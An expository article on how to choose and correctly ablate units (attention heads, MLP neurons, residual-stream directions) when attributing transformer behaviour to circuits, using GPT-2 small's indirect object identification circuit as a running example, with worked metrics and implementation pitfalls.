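# Choosing the unit in ablation-based attribution for transformer circuits: attention heads, MLP neurons and residual-stream directions

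## What circuits, units and ablation are

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Much of their work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A standard way to find out which parts of a transformer produce a behaviour is ablation, in which the researcher removes or replaces a part, runs the model again, and measures how much the behaviour changes. The researcher must first decide what counts as a part, or unit. The usual candidates are attention heads, MLP neurons and directions in the residual stream, all of which come from the layout of a transformer layer.

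### The parts of a layer

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. At each token position the model keeps a vector, which starts out as an embedding of the token there. Every layer adds something to this vector, and the running sum is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update for one layer as

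r_new = r_old + a + m

where a is the output of the layer's attention block and m the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. After the last layer a final matrix turns the stream into logits. Layers have no other channel between them: as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) put it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, each layer "reads" from the stream by a linear projection and "writes" back to it by addition.

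The attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, takes the weighted sum of vectors it derives from the stream at those positions, and adds a linear transformation of that sum to the stream at the current position. This moves information from one token to another. Textbook descriptions stack the results of all the heads and multiply the stack by one large output matrix, which Elhage and colleagues point out is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding up the products. So it makes sense to speak of one head's contribution, and to remove it while leaving the others alone.

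The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer hidden vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, and projects the result back down to the width of the stream. Each entry of the hidden vector, after the nonlinearity, is an MLP neuron. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, describes a neuron as the simplest possible reader and writer, which takes the projection of the stream onto one direction, applies the nonlinearity, and adds the result to the stream along another direction. Some authors use "neuron" for any coordinate of any hidden vector, whether or not it has passed through a nonlinearity, and the two usages are easy to confuse when comparing results.

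The residual stream has a fixed number of coordinates, but nothing in the architecture makes them special. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. In their terms, the stream has no privileged basis. The information it carries may therefore lie along any direction, and a direction's value on a given input is the projection of the stream onto it. The MLP's hidden vector is different because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, so a rotation would change the result.

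A good deal of the evidence on circuits comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) lists its standard configuration as 12 layers with 12 heads each, a residual stream 768 dimensions wide and 3,072 neurons in each MLP. The model therefore has 144 heads and 36,864 MLP neurons.

### A running example

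The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" is "Mary". The correct answer in this task is the name that occurs only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) named the task indirect object identification and traced a circuit of attention heads for it in GPT-2 small.

They mostly measured the behaviour with the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences of this type, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. It gave the right name a mean probability of only 49%, since other continuations ("the", "her") are also possible. The logit difference does not include those continuations, and anything in the model that raises both names' logits equally, such as a prediction that some name comes next, cancels out.

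The example also needs a counterfactual input, a second sentence that differs from the first only in what is being studied. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, provides eight counterfactuals for each sentence. One puts a third name in the second clause, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave an apple to", so neither Mary nor John is the right answer. Another makes Mary the giver ("Mary gave an apple to"), which changes the right answer to "John".

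The choice of counterfactual affects the size of every measurement that follows. The logit difference should fall to around zero with Bob in the sentence and to roughly minus its original value with the names swapped, so the same unit can appear to matter about twice as much under the swap. Mueller and colleagues argue that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If it replaces the right name with a random one, the analysis finds what distinguishes the right name from a random name, which is not quite the same as what produces the right name.

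### What to put in the unit's place

One cannot simply delete a head or a neuron, because later layers still expect a number or a vector from it. Ablation always means substitution, and researchers commonly use four kinds of substitute:

- Zero ablation sets the unit's value to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average value over some reference set of inputs.
- Counterfactual ablation sets it to the value that the unit takes on the counterfactual input. Many papers call this activation patching.
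- Optimal ablation sets it to a constant, the same for every input, which the researcher finds by training: the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to those of the full model.

Zero ablation is the easiest kind to carry out but the hardest to justify. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the model may rely on the unit's average as a constant offset. They also found the results of zero ablation noisy. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, adds that a head with zero output never occurs in training, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers unfamiliar input rather than from losing what the head computes.

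Mean ablation preserves the offset. It removes what varies across the reference set and keeps what stays constant, so the choice of reference set matters. Every sentence in the indirect object task repeats one name, so averaging a head's output over these sentences preserves the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

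The advantage of counterfactual ablation is that the unit only takes values the model produces on a sentence almost identical to the original. The disadvantage is that someone must write the sentence pairs, which is easy for a template about Mary and John but may be impossible for a behaviour that doesn't follow a fixed template.

Li and Janson (2024) argue for optimal ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They distinguish two ways in which a substitute value can hurt the model's performance. It can delete information about the input, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call "spoofing", so that later layers treat the sentence as a different one or enter a state that no training input caused. Zero, mean and optimal ablation all delete everything the unit conveys about the particular input, so if one does more damage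 than another, the excess must come from spoofing. Optimal ablation does the least damage by construction.

They tested this on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, ablating attention heads and whole MLP blocks. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. If their argument is right, most of the damage from zero ablation on this task does not come from losing information. They also ranked the components by importance under each method. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean and 0.590 for zero. This shows that optimal and counterfactual ablation largely agree, but not that either ranking is correct. Two analysts who differ only in the value they substitute can therefore get different lists of important components, and the difference may be large if one of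 them uses zero ablation.

### From scores to circuits

An attribution score estimates how much a unit contributes to a chosen output. The most direct score comes from ablation. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) defines a unit's effect as the metric's value with the unit ablated minus its value in the untouched model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference for the Mary sentence is 3.5 and that ablating one head lowers it to 2.1. The effect is −1.4. Other authors subtract in the opposite order, so that a useful unit gets a positive score. Either way, the score measures the effect of removing one unit while all the others stay in place. If two heads can each supply the right name alone, ablating only one of them changes little, and both may score near zero.

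A circuit is a subset of the model's units, called nodes, that a researcher proposes as the cause of the behaviour. Often the circuit also specifies edges, the contributions of one node's output to another node's input. Edges are well defined because the residual stream is a sum. A head in layer 9 reads exactly the embedding plus everything that earlier heads and neurons wrote, so a researcher can replace a single term of that sum in that head's input alone. To build a circuit, a researcher typically scores all the candidates, keeps those above some threshold, ablates everything else at once, and checks whether the behaviour remains.

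Faithfulness measures how much of it is. In the form that Marks and colleagues use,

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the average of the metric, such as the logit difference, over a set of inputs. M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. We subtract m(∅) because a fully ablated model may still assign different logits to the two answers. If m(M) = 3.5, m(∅) = 0.5 and m(C) = 2.9, then faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80% of the behaviour. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out units that make the right answer less likely.

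A faithful circuit may still be only part of the story. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits side by side, either of which is enough. Each circuit alone is perfectly faithful, yet an explanation that mentions only one of them misses half of the mechanism. Completeness is meant to catch this. The current formula is the same as before, except that the researcher now ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model, written M∖C:

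completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If the logit difference without the circuit is 1.1, completeness is (1.1 − 0.5) / 3.0 = 0.2. Despite the name, lower completeness is better, and a perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an 11-neuron circuit for a single prompt, with faithfulness 0.95 and completeness 0.2. These scores use zero ablation and the probability of one word, so they are not comparable with scores that use mean ablation and logit differences.

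A low value of this completeness score may not indicate that the circuit contains everything relevant, because, as Mueller and colleagues remark, it is easy to wreck a model's performance without ablating the whole circuit. For example, suppose head A feeds two heads, B and B′, either of which can produce the answer. The circuit {A, B} is perfectly faithful. Ablating it also makes B′ fail, because B′ no longer receives anything useful from A, so completeness is a perfect 0 even though the circuit omits B′.

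The original definition of completeness, from Wang and colleagues, would reveal the mistake. It requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike after the researcher removes any subset of the circuit's nodes from both. If the researcher removes B, the full model still works through B′, but the circuit fails. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so researchers can only sample them. Both definitions are still in use (*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) keeps the original), so readers need to know which one a completeness figure is based on to interpret it.

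### The number of units

Exact ablation takes one forward pass per unit, meaning one run of the model over the batch of test inputs. This is fast for attention heads. Huang ablated all 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time, and the whole pipeline, including control experiments, took 199 seconds on a ten-core processor without a GPU. The model has 256 times as many MLP neurons as heads, so the same job would take about 14 hours for neurons if the time grew in proportion.

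Fourteen hours is slow but feasible, and for a small model one might just wait. But the count is usually higher than 36,864. Wang and colleagues and Arora and colleagues both treat the same unit at different token positions as different nodes. The Mary sentence has 14 tokens, including the comma, which makes 2,016 head nodes and 516,096 neuron nodes. Edges are even more numerous. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues count 9,504 pairs of heads in which one can write to the other through a given input channel, and 622,854,144 such pairs of neurons. Most work on fine-grained units therefore replaces exact ablation with gradient estimates, which score all the units in a few passes but introduce their own errors.

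Directions cannot be tested exhaustively, because a space of 768 dimensions contains infinitely many unit vectors and each is a candidate. Restricting the search to nearly orthogonal directions does not help much, since the number that fit grows exponentially with the width of the space. The researcher must first get a set of candidate directions, for example by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. The results then depend on how the candidates were chosen as well as on the ablation.

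Heads take the least compute to ablate, but a head is a large object that may do several unrelated things. Marks and colleagues regard both heads and neurons as too hard to interpret for many purposes, so they moved to learned directions. Arora and colleagues disagree about neurons. On a test of subject-verb agreement, they found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control the behaviour of a model with 8 billion parameters. Which unit should one choose, and does a method that gives good scores for one kind of unit also do so for another?

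## Why attention heads are the usual unit

Most ablation studies of transformers have used attention heads because the outputs of heads add together, there are few heads, researchers can look at what a head attends to, and the early studies of heads went well. Some of these reasons concern only how easy heads are to study, rather than how a transformer computes, which matters to anyone deciding how far to trust a result about heads.

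### Heads add up

In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, a head multiplies the stream vector x_j at each position j by a value matrix W_V, weights the results by A_ij for the current position i, and multiplies their sum by an output matrix W_O. Given the weights, all of this is linear, so the output of the whole layer at position i is

a_i = Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_O^h W_V^h x_j

where h runs over the heads. The weights depend on two further matrices, for queries and keys. The head gives position j the score x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. (This leaves out normalisation and scaling.) So W_Q and W_K determine where a head looks, and W_V and W_O determine what it moves from there. In GPT-2 small each head works in 64 dimensions, so it can read from and write to only a small part of the 768-dimensional stream.

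*Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) gives this additivity as its reason for choosing heads. It multiplies each head's term in the sum by a gate g_h. Setting the gate to 1 leaves the head unchanged, and setting it to 0 is zero ablation.

But additivity is not unique to heads. An MLP block's output is also a sum, in which each neuron contributes its activation times its output vector. Heads can be split further, and *Beyond Components* reports separate computations along different singular directions within one head. Two heads can also be grouped, and their combined output still adds to the residual stream. So additivity guarantees that a researcher can remove a head cleanly, but not that a head is the right size of unit.

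The softmax provides a better argument for treating heads as units. Each head has its own softmax, so its attention weights depend only on its own queries and keys. Mixing the query coordinates of two heads would generally change those weights. The boundary between heads is therefore real in much the same way as the boundary between MLP neurons, because in both cases a nonlinearity is applied to each unit separately. However, this argument applies only to the attention weights. Later layers receive the sum a_i, without information about which head supplied which part.

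Although the outputs of attention heads add together, the effects of ablating them don't necessarily add, because later layers are nonlinear. Ablating two heads together may do much more or much less damage than the two separate ablations would suggest.

### Heads are few

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 36,864 MLP neurons, so ablating every head takes far less compute than ablating every neuron. The difference is even larger for the many questions that concern combinations of units. One could ablate all 10,296 pairs of heads, but there are about 679 million pairs of neurons. Working with fewer units also leaves time for control experiments.

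GPT-2 small has only 144 heads because each head is large. A head has 196,608 weights in its four matrices, while a neuron has 1,536 in its input and output vectors. The designers chose the number of heads before training, so the number is not evidence that the model performs 144 separable functions.

With few units, it is also easier to find a good circuit by luck. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that come out of a collider, by whether a top quark produced them. The model has 16 heads. A circuit of six recovered 97.3% of the full model's AUC, a measure of classification on which guessing scores 0.5. They also drew six heads at random many times, and their circuit came in at the 96th percentile of these draws, so about one random set in 25 did at least as well.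 There are 8,008 ways to choose six heads from 16, which implies that some 320 other sets would match the circuit. Rai and Ganguly regard the result as significant. It is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that these six heads in particular are the mechanism.

### Looking at attention patterns

A head's attention weights form a table with one row per position, and a researcher can often guess from it what the head does. The best-known case is the induction head. If a text contains token A followed by B, and A then occurs again, an induction head attends from the second A back to B, which is visible at a glance in the table, and makes B more likely to come next.

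*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool Anthropic built for this kind of inspection. It shows a head's attention on many texts and can split an attention score into contributions from pairs of learned features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. In a poem, one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not appeared earlier, so this could not be ordinary induction. The feature pairs showed that the head was matching the vowel sound at the end of a line. It then copied what followed, a line break, as any induction head would.

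Other heads were much harder to interpret. One attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated remark. The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written features for Zambia into the residual stream at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The head seems to attend between things that belong to different sets. It was tested on 185 constructed sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country when one of them did not. In 98% of these, it attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others. Nobody could have worked out this rule from the tokens alone, and even knowing it, Luger and colleagues found many natural examples that did not clearly fit. They also remark that heads are harder to visualise than neurons and, if so, ease of interpretation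 is a poor reason to prefer heads.

A more basic problem is that an attention pattern may not indicate a function at all. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) compared patterns with ablation effects at successive points in training. In two models, ablating the heads that later attended to the first token of the text was already harmful about 2 billion training tokens before that pattern appeared. At one checkpoint, heads attended sharply to the previous token, but ablating them had no distinctive effect. Attention patterns are a good source of hypotheses, but testing those hypotheses still requires ablation.

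### The early successes

The use of heads as the unit began with attempts to make transformers smaller. *HydraHead* (2026) recounts that Voita and colleagues (2019) found heads with three recognisable specialities (position, syntax and rare words) and could remove most of the others with little loss of quality. Michel and colleagues (2019) found that on many tasks a small fraction of the heads accounted for most of a model's ability. These results made it natural to treat a head as something a model either needs or can do without.

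Elhage and colleagues then studied models without MLPs, partly because they had had much less success in understanding MLPs. They call the omission a major weakness. Their small models contained induction heads. Xu (2026) notes in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* that Olsson and colleagues (2022) connected the emergence of such heads during pretraining to a sudden improvement in the model's use of its context.

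The discovery of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small did the most to establish attention heads as the usual unit. To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues developed path patching, a form of counterfactual ablation. They ran the model on a sentence such as the one about Mary and John, but replaced one head's output along chosen paths with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. The paths could pass through MLPs but not through other heads, so the method isolates the head's direct effect on a chosen receiver, such as the logits or the queries of a later head.

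They worked backwards from the answer. Replacing the direct contribution of any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads attended to the right name with an average weight of 0.59. To see whether they copied what they attended to, the researchers took the stream vector at a name, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, and read off the logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then asked which heads influenced the queries of these three, which heads influenced those in turn, and so on back towards the input. The result was 26 heads in seven classes:

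| Class | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to "went" and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
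| Name movers | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | At the final "to", write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name when the regular name movers are missing |

The signal that a name is a repeat consists mostly of a pointer to where "John" first occurred, rather than the name itself. Altering only the position information coming out of the duplicate token and induction heads reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

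The account also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating Mary's name as well should cause more errors. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 0.7% of cases originally, and in 23% after a sentence like "Mary had a good day" was added. With an extra sentence about John instead, the share was 0.4%. This is good evidence that the roles in the table describe what the heads do, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of adding the sentence without knowing the circuit.

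By the paper's own tests, the circuit is faithful but incomplete. It recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. But a search for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model differently found sets that opened a gap of 3.09 between the two, nearly as large as the full model's logit difference.

Wang and colleagues never ablated MLPs while searching for the circuit, so it could contain only heads. Its 26 heads therefore don't show that the task depends on heads alone. In a side experiment, removing all the MLPs after the first layer left the model unable to do the task.

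### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues ablated all three known name movers together to check that they had not missed any. They expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Other heads had taken over, and Wang and colleagues picked out the eight with the largest direct effect on the logits after the ablation. In the intact model, four of these already behaved much like name movers, and the other four did something else, such as attending equally to both names. Researchers now often call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so trains the model to tolerate damage, but did not test this.

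Backup heads can distort a ranking based on the damage from ablating heads one at a time. Path patching to the logits gives the name movers large scores because it holds the other heads fixed. In ordinary ablation, every later head recomputes its output, and the backups compensate for most of the loss. Both results are correct, but path patching measures what a head contributes in the intact model, while ablation measures what the model would lose without it.

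Ablating heads in groups helps only if the group includes every head that can compensate for the others. In this circuit, that group has eleven heads (three name movers and eight backups), so a search through pairs of heads would not find it.

### Shared heads and split functions

A head can have more than one function. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that earlier work had described as measuring the width of a line of text, which it does by attending from one line break to the previous one. They found that when the tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", the head also attends from the second piece to the first. It does the same for long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The three behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs.

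An ablation score for this head depends on the text. Someone studying line breaks would conclude that it is a line-width head, and someone studying dates would conclude that it is a date head, each with sound evidence. The date behaviour also has an unexpected limit, since the head attends strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986.

A narrow task can also make a head look more specialised than it is. Earlier work found another head that picks the right option in multiple-choice questions. On general text, it appears to pick out whatever the model is about to mention again. Luger and colleagues think this is one broad behaviour rather than several, but they are not sure.

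Conversely, one job can involve several heads. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the Mary and John task. A one-head model narrowed the answer to the two names but could not select the right one, while a one-layer model with two heads solved the task perfectly. In the two-head model, one head wrote roughly the sum of the two names into the residual stream and the other wrote roughly their difference, so the wrong name cancelled out.

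Because of this division of labour, the logit difference may not reflect the first head's contribution. In an idealised case, the first head adds 1 to both names' logits, while the second adds 1 to the right name's logit and subtracts 1 from the wrong name's. The logit difference is 2, and all of it comes from the second head, so ablating the first head leaves it unchanged and the first head scores zero. Yet ablating the first head cuts the right name's lead over every name other than these two from 2 to 1.

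Some functions may require more than one head, even in principle. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) cites a proof that computing the parity of n bits (whether the number of ones is odd) requires exactly n heads. It also describes a case where a linear classifier could barely read parity from any single head's output but could read it almost perfectly from the combined outputs.

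These tasks are artificial. The best evidence from ordinary text comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which splits the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple components. It trains the components so that the model needs only a few of them on any given input, and ablating any combination of the others does little harm. The method allows a component to span more than one head, and every query and key component did.

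Bushnaq and colleagues note that this is weak evidence by itself, because a component may have some weight in a head without doing anything there, so they also tried ablation. The model has a head that looks like a textbook previous-token head, although only about 60% of its attention goes to the previous token. Ablating a single query component greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in this head and in every other head of the layer that had attended strongly to them. Ablating any other query component had no visible effect. Attention to recent tokens therefore seems to be one mechanism that operates through several heads at once.

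The heads involved appear to read somewhat different information from those recent tokens, though the measurements are close to what random matrices would give. If so, the heads share a rule for which tokens to attend to but carry different information from them. Dividing the layer by head would then split the shared rule across several units, while dividing it by rule would group together heads that carry different information.

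### A case where the computation is known

When researchers can't interpret a head in a real language model, the reason is unclear. The head may do several jobs or only part of one, or the researchers may have divided the model the wrong way. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) avoids this ambiguity by training transformers on data for which theory specifies the correct computation.

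Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained a model on data from five small random processes running side by side. At each step, three of the processes emitted one of 3 symbols and two emitted one of 4, which makes 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations, and each combination became a single token. The model received only these tokens, with no indication that each stood for five separate symbols. To predict the next token, it had to track what the past implied about the state of each process. Tracking all five jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately takes 2 per process, or 10 in total. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, and each process had its own subspace at right angles to the others.

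So the residual stream divides neatly into factors, but the ICML paper finds that the heads updating those factors need not divide in the same way. In some cases a head specialised in one factor. In others, several heads jointly updated one factor, or a single head contributed to several. The outcome depended on the number of heads, the course of training, and the spectrum of the process (the eigenvalues that determine how the influence of an old observation fades).

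The formula for the layer's output explains why there is so much freedom. Prediction requires the right total in each factor's subspace, regardless of which heads contribute to it.

The spectrum probably matters because of the softmax. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) derived the attention pattern of a model's first layer from the eigenvalue ζ of a simple process, though it notes that the match breaks down when the layer has many heads. The influence of an observation d steps back is proportional to ζ^d, so if ζ is negative, the influence changes sign with every step. A single head can't reproduce this, because the softmax never gives negative attention weights and the head applies the same value and output matrices at every distance. Two heads can, if one covers the even distances and the other the odd ones with the opposite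 sign.

Individual attention patterns can be unreadable even when their total is exactly right, so the ICML paper introduces a measure of the total, called effective subspace attention. It combines each head's attention pattern with what the head's value and output matrices send into a given factor's subspace. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a factor requires information from the previous token with a total weight of 0.5. In model X, one head attends to that token with weight 0.5 and passes the factor on at strength 1. In model Y, one head attends with weight 0.9 at strength 1 and another with weight 0.8 at strength −0.5. Model Y's total is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, the same as model X's, even though their attention patterns are very different.

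In model Y, zero-ablating the first head would change the total from 0.5 to −0.4, and zero-ablating the second would raise it to 0.9. The first head would seem essential and the second harmful, even though they jointly produce one correct number. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small might be another example. Wang and colleagues instead guess that these heads help the model hedge its predictions.

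The ICML result shows that heads may not separate cleanly even when the underlying factors do. We can't infer from it how often language models share computation between heads, because natural text has no known factors to compare with. Some indirect evidence suggests that training determines the heads' total contribution more firmly than each head's share of it. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compared heads across independent training runs and found that those in the middle layers were the least stable, whereas the residual stream was comparatively stable.

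### Random heads as a control

Researchers still use heads as the unit, but in careful studies they no longer treat damage from an ablation as proof of a role. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, lists the usual grounds for assigning a role to a component: removing it harms the behaviour, its activation linearly encodes information about the task, and restoring the activation repairs the harm. The harm alone may mean little, because ablating any few heads in the same layer might do just as much. Researchers can test this by ablating other heads in that layer and comparing the damage.

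In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text, and identified four heads in its first layer as the circuit. Ablating them cut accuracy from about 0.96 to about 0.20. Ablating four other heads from the same layer had no effect, and neither did ablating ten random heads from later layers. This is about as convincing as a head-level result gets. Xu repeated the training from six random starts, and each time the model learned the task with different heads. This is not very surprising, because nothing distinguishes the heads in a layer before training, but it means that a claim about a particular head applies only to the model in which it was found.

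Xu also reports that a circuit of three to six induction heads is causally necessary in every model tested, up to one with 7 billion parameters. The evidence for this is weaker. On the random tokens used in the test, the three largest models predicted the right token only 1% to 5% of the time before any ablation, so there was little behaviour for ablation to remove.

The same problem affects *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery*. Xu grouped heads that tend to focus on the same inputs and compared the effect of ablating each group with that of ablating five random sets of equal size. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, ablating a group of five heads raised the loss by 1.85, against an average of 0.60 for the random sets. Accuracy fell from 1% to 0.25%, a difference of 15 sentences out of 2,000. The loss and the logit of the right token are more informative here than accuracy.

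The ablation control prevented a false discovery in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. One group of heads had a statistical score three standard deviations above chance, but ablating it improved the model's predictions.

One of Xu's results may be another sign of self-repair. In Pythia 1B, ablating a group lowered the logit of the correct token by 52.5 standard deviations relative to the random sets, but raised the loss by only 1.95. Xu infers that later parts of the model made up for most of the damage. Another possible explanation is that the ablation lowered every token's logit by a similar amount, which would hardly change the probabilities or the loss. The standard deviation is also a rough estimate, because it comes from only five random sets.

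### Which reasons concern the model

Of the four reasons, only additivity is a fact about how transformers compute, and it is just as true of neurons. Heads differ from neurons in that each has its own softmax, so heads are separate when attention weights are computed, but their outputs are no longer separate once they are added to the residual stream. The small number of heads saves computation and attention patterns are easy to inspect, but these are conveniences for the researcher, and the patterns are not always reliable. The early successes are partly evidence about the model, because the indirect object circuit predicted an error that nobody had built into it, but they are also partly a result of looking only at heads. A head is therefore a sensible place to intervene, but the claim that it has a function of its own needs separate evidence from tests on more than one kind of text, ablation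 of the head together with its likely backups, and comparison with random heads from the same layer.

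## How to ablate a head, a neuron or a direction correctly

Each kind of unit has a particular place in the forward pass where a researcher can change one unit without changing its neighbours. Code that intervenes somewhere else usually still runs and produces a ranking, so the mistake is easy to miss.

### Attention heads

An attention layer concatenates its heads' outputs o_1, …, o_H and multiplies the result by the output matrix W_O. To ablate head h, the researcher replaces o_h before this multiplication. In code, this can be done with a pre-hook on the output projection. A pre-hook is a function that runs just before a module and can edit its input. Xu gives the slice to replace as columns h·d_head up to (but not including) (h+1)·d_head, counting heads from 0. In GPT-2 small, d_head is 64, so head 3 occupies columns 192 to 255.

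A head's columns should be edited before the attention layer's output projection. In GPT-2 small the vector has 768 entries both before and after the projection, so it is easy to edit columns 192 to 255 in the wrong place. After the projection, every entry is a sum over all twelve heads. Suppose a layer has two heads, and the first writes (2, 1) to the residual stream while the second writes (2, −2). The layer's output is (4, −1). Removing the first head should leave (2, −2), but setting the first entry of the output to zero gives (0, −1), which is neither head's contribution.

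Huang found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences in an October 2026 audit. The model had to complete sequences of the form "w1 w2 w3 w4. w1 w2 w3" with w4, where each w is a common English word. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small with the correct hook and with the wrong one, and recorded how far the log-probability of the right word fell. The wrong hook's ranking of heads was close to worthless on this task. Across heads, the correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, and the two top-five lists had no head in common. On DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again had no overlap.

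With the correct hook, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the examples and tested them on the other half, ablating heads only one at a time. Ablating a chosen head lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for sets drawn from the same layers. None of the 1,000 draws of either kind reached 0.412. The same-layer draws excluded the five chosen heads, which would have raised the control average.

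So the five heads matter for copying, but they may matter just as much for other tasks. Huang compared their effect on copying with their effect on simple addition. The difference between the two effects was larger than for most random sets of heads, but not convincingly (p = 0.078), and it shrank in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). Huang does not claim that the five heads carry out induction. Three of them are in the first layer, where a standard induction head cannot be because it depends on the output of an earlier layer.

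The audit also shows why accuracy is a poor measure here. GPT-2 small got none of the additions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so an ablation could make it much less confident without changing a single answer. Log-probability can change in both cases. Addition is still a weak control task, because a change in the probability of an answer the model cannot work out is hard to interpret. A task the model can do would have been better.

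Even a correct hook does not reveal backup heads, which do little until other heads fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) measures each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with a chosen set of heads removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. On the Mary and John task, with the three name movers removed, this ranking separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score that uses only the intact model. Removing three other heads instead did similar damage, but the AUC fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The method needs only two passes per head, but the researcher must already know which heads to remove first.

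#### Shared keys and values

Most current open-weight models use grouped-query attention, in which heads share key and value weights (*PeekKV*, 2026). Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 key/value heads, so four query heads share each key/value head (*QK-Wanda*, 2026). Each query head still has its own queries, attention weights and block of the output matrix, so the recipe above still removes exactly one query head.

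When several query heads share a key/value head, intervening on its keys or values affects all of them. In the models of *Periodic Weak Spots* (2026), some layers have 16 query heads and 4 key/value heads, so ablating all the query heads that read one key/value head replaces four heads' outputs, 512 numbers in total. A report that "head 5" matters should therefore specify whether it is a query head or a key/value head.

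The width of the slice needs checking too. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) points out that a head's width need not equal the stream's width divided by the number of heads. Code that assumes it does may cut across two heads. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) avoids this by computing the slice from the actual width of the projection's input.

#### Token positions

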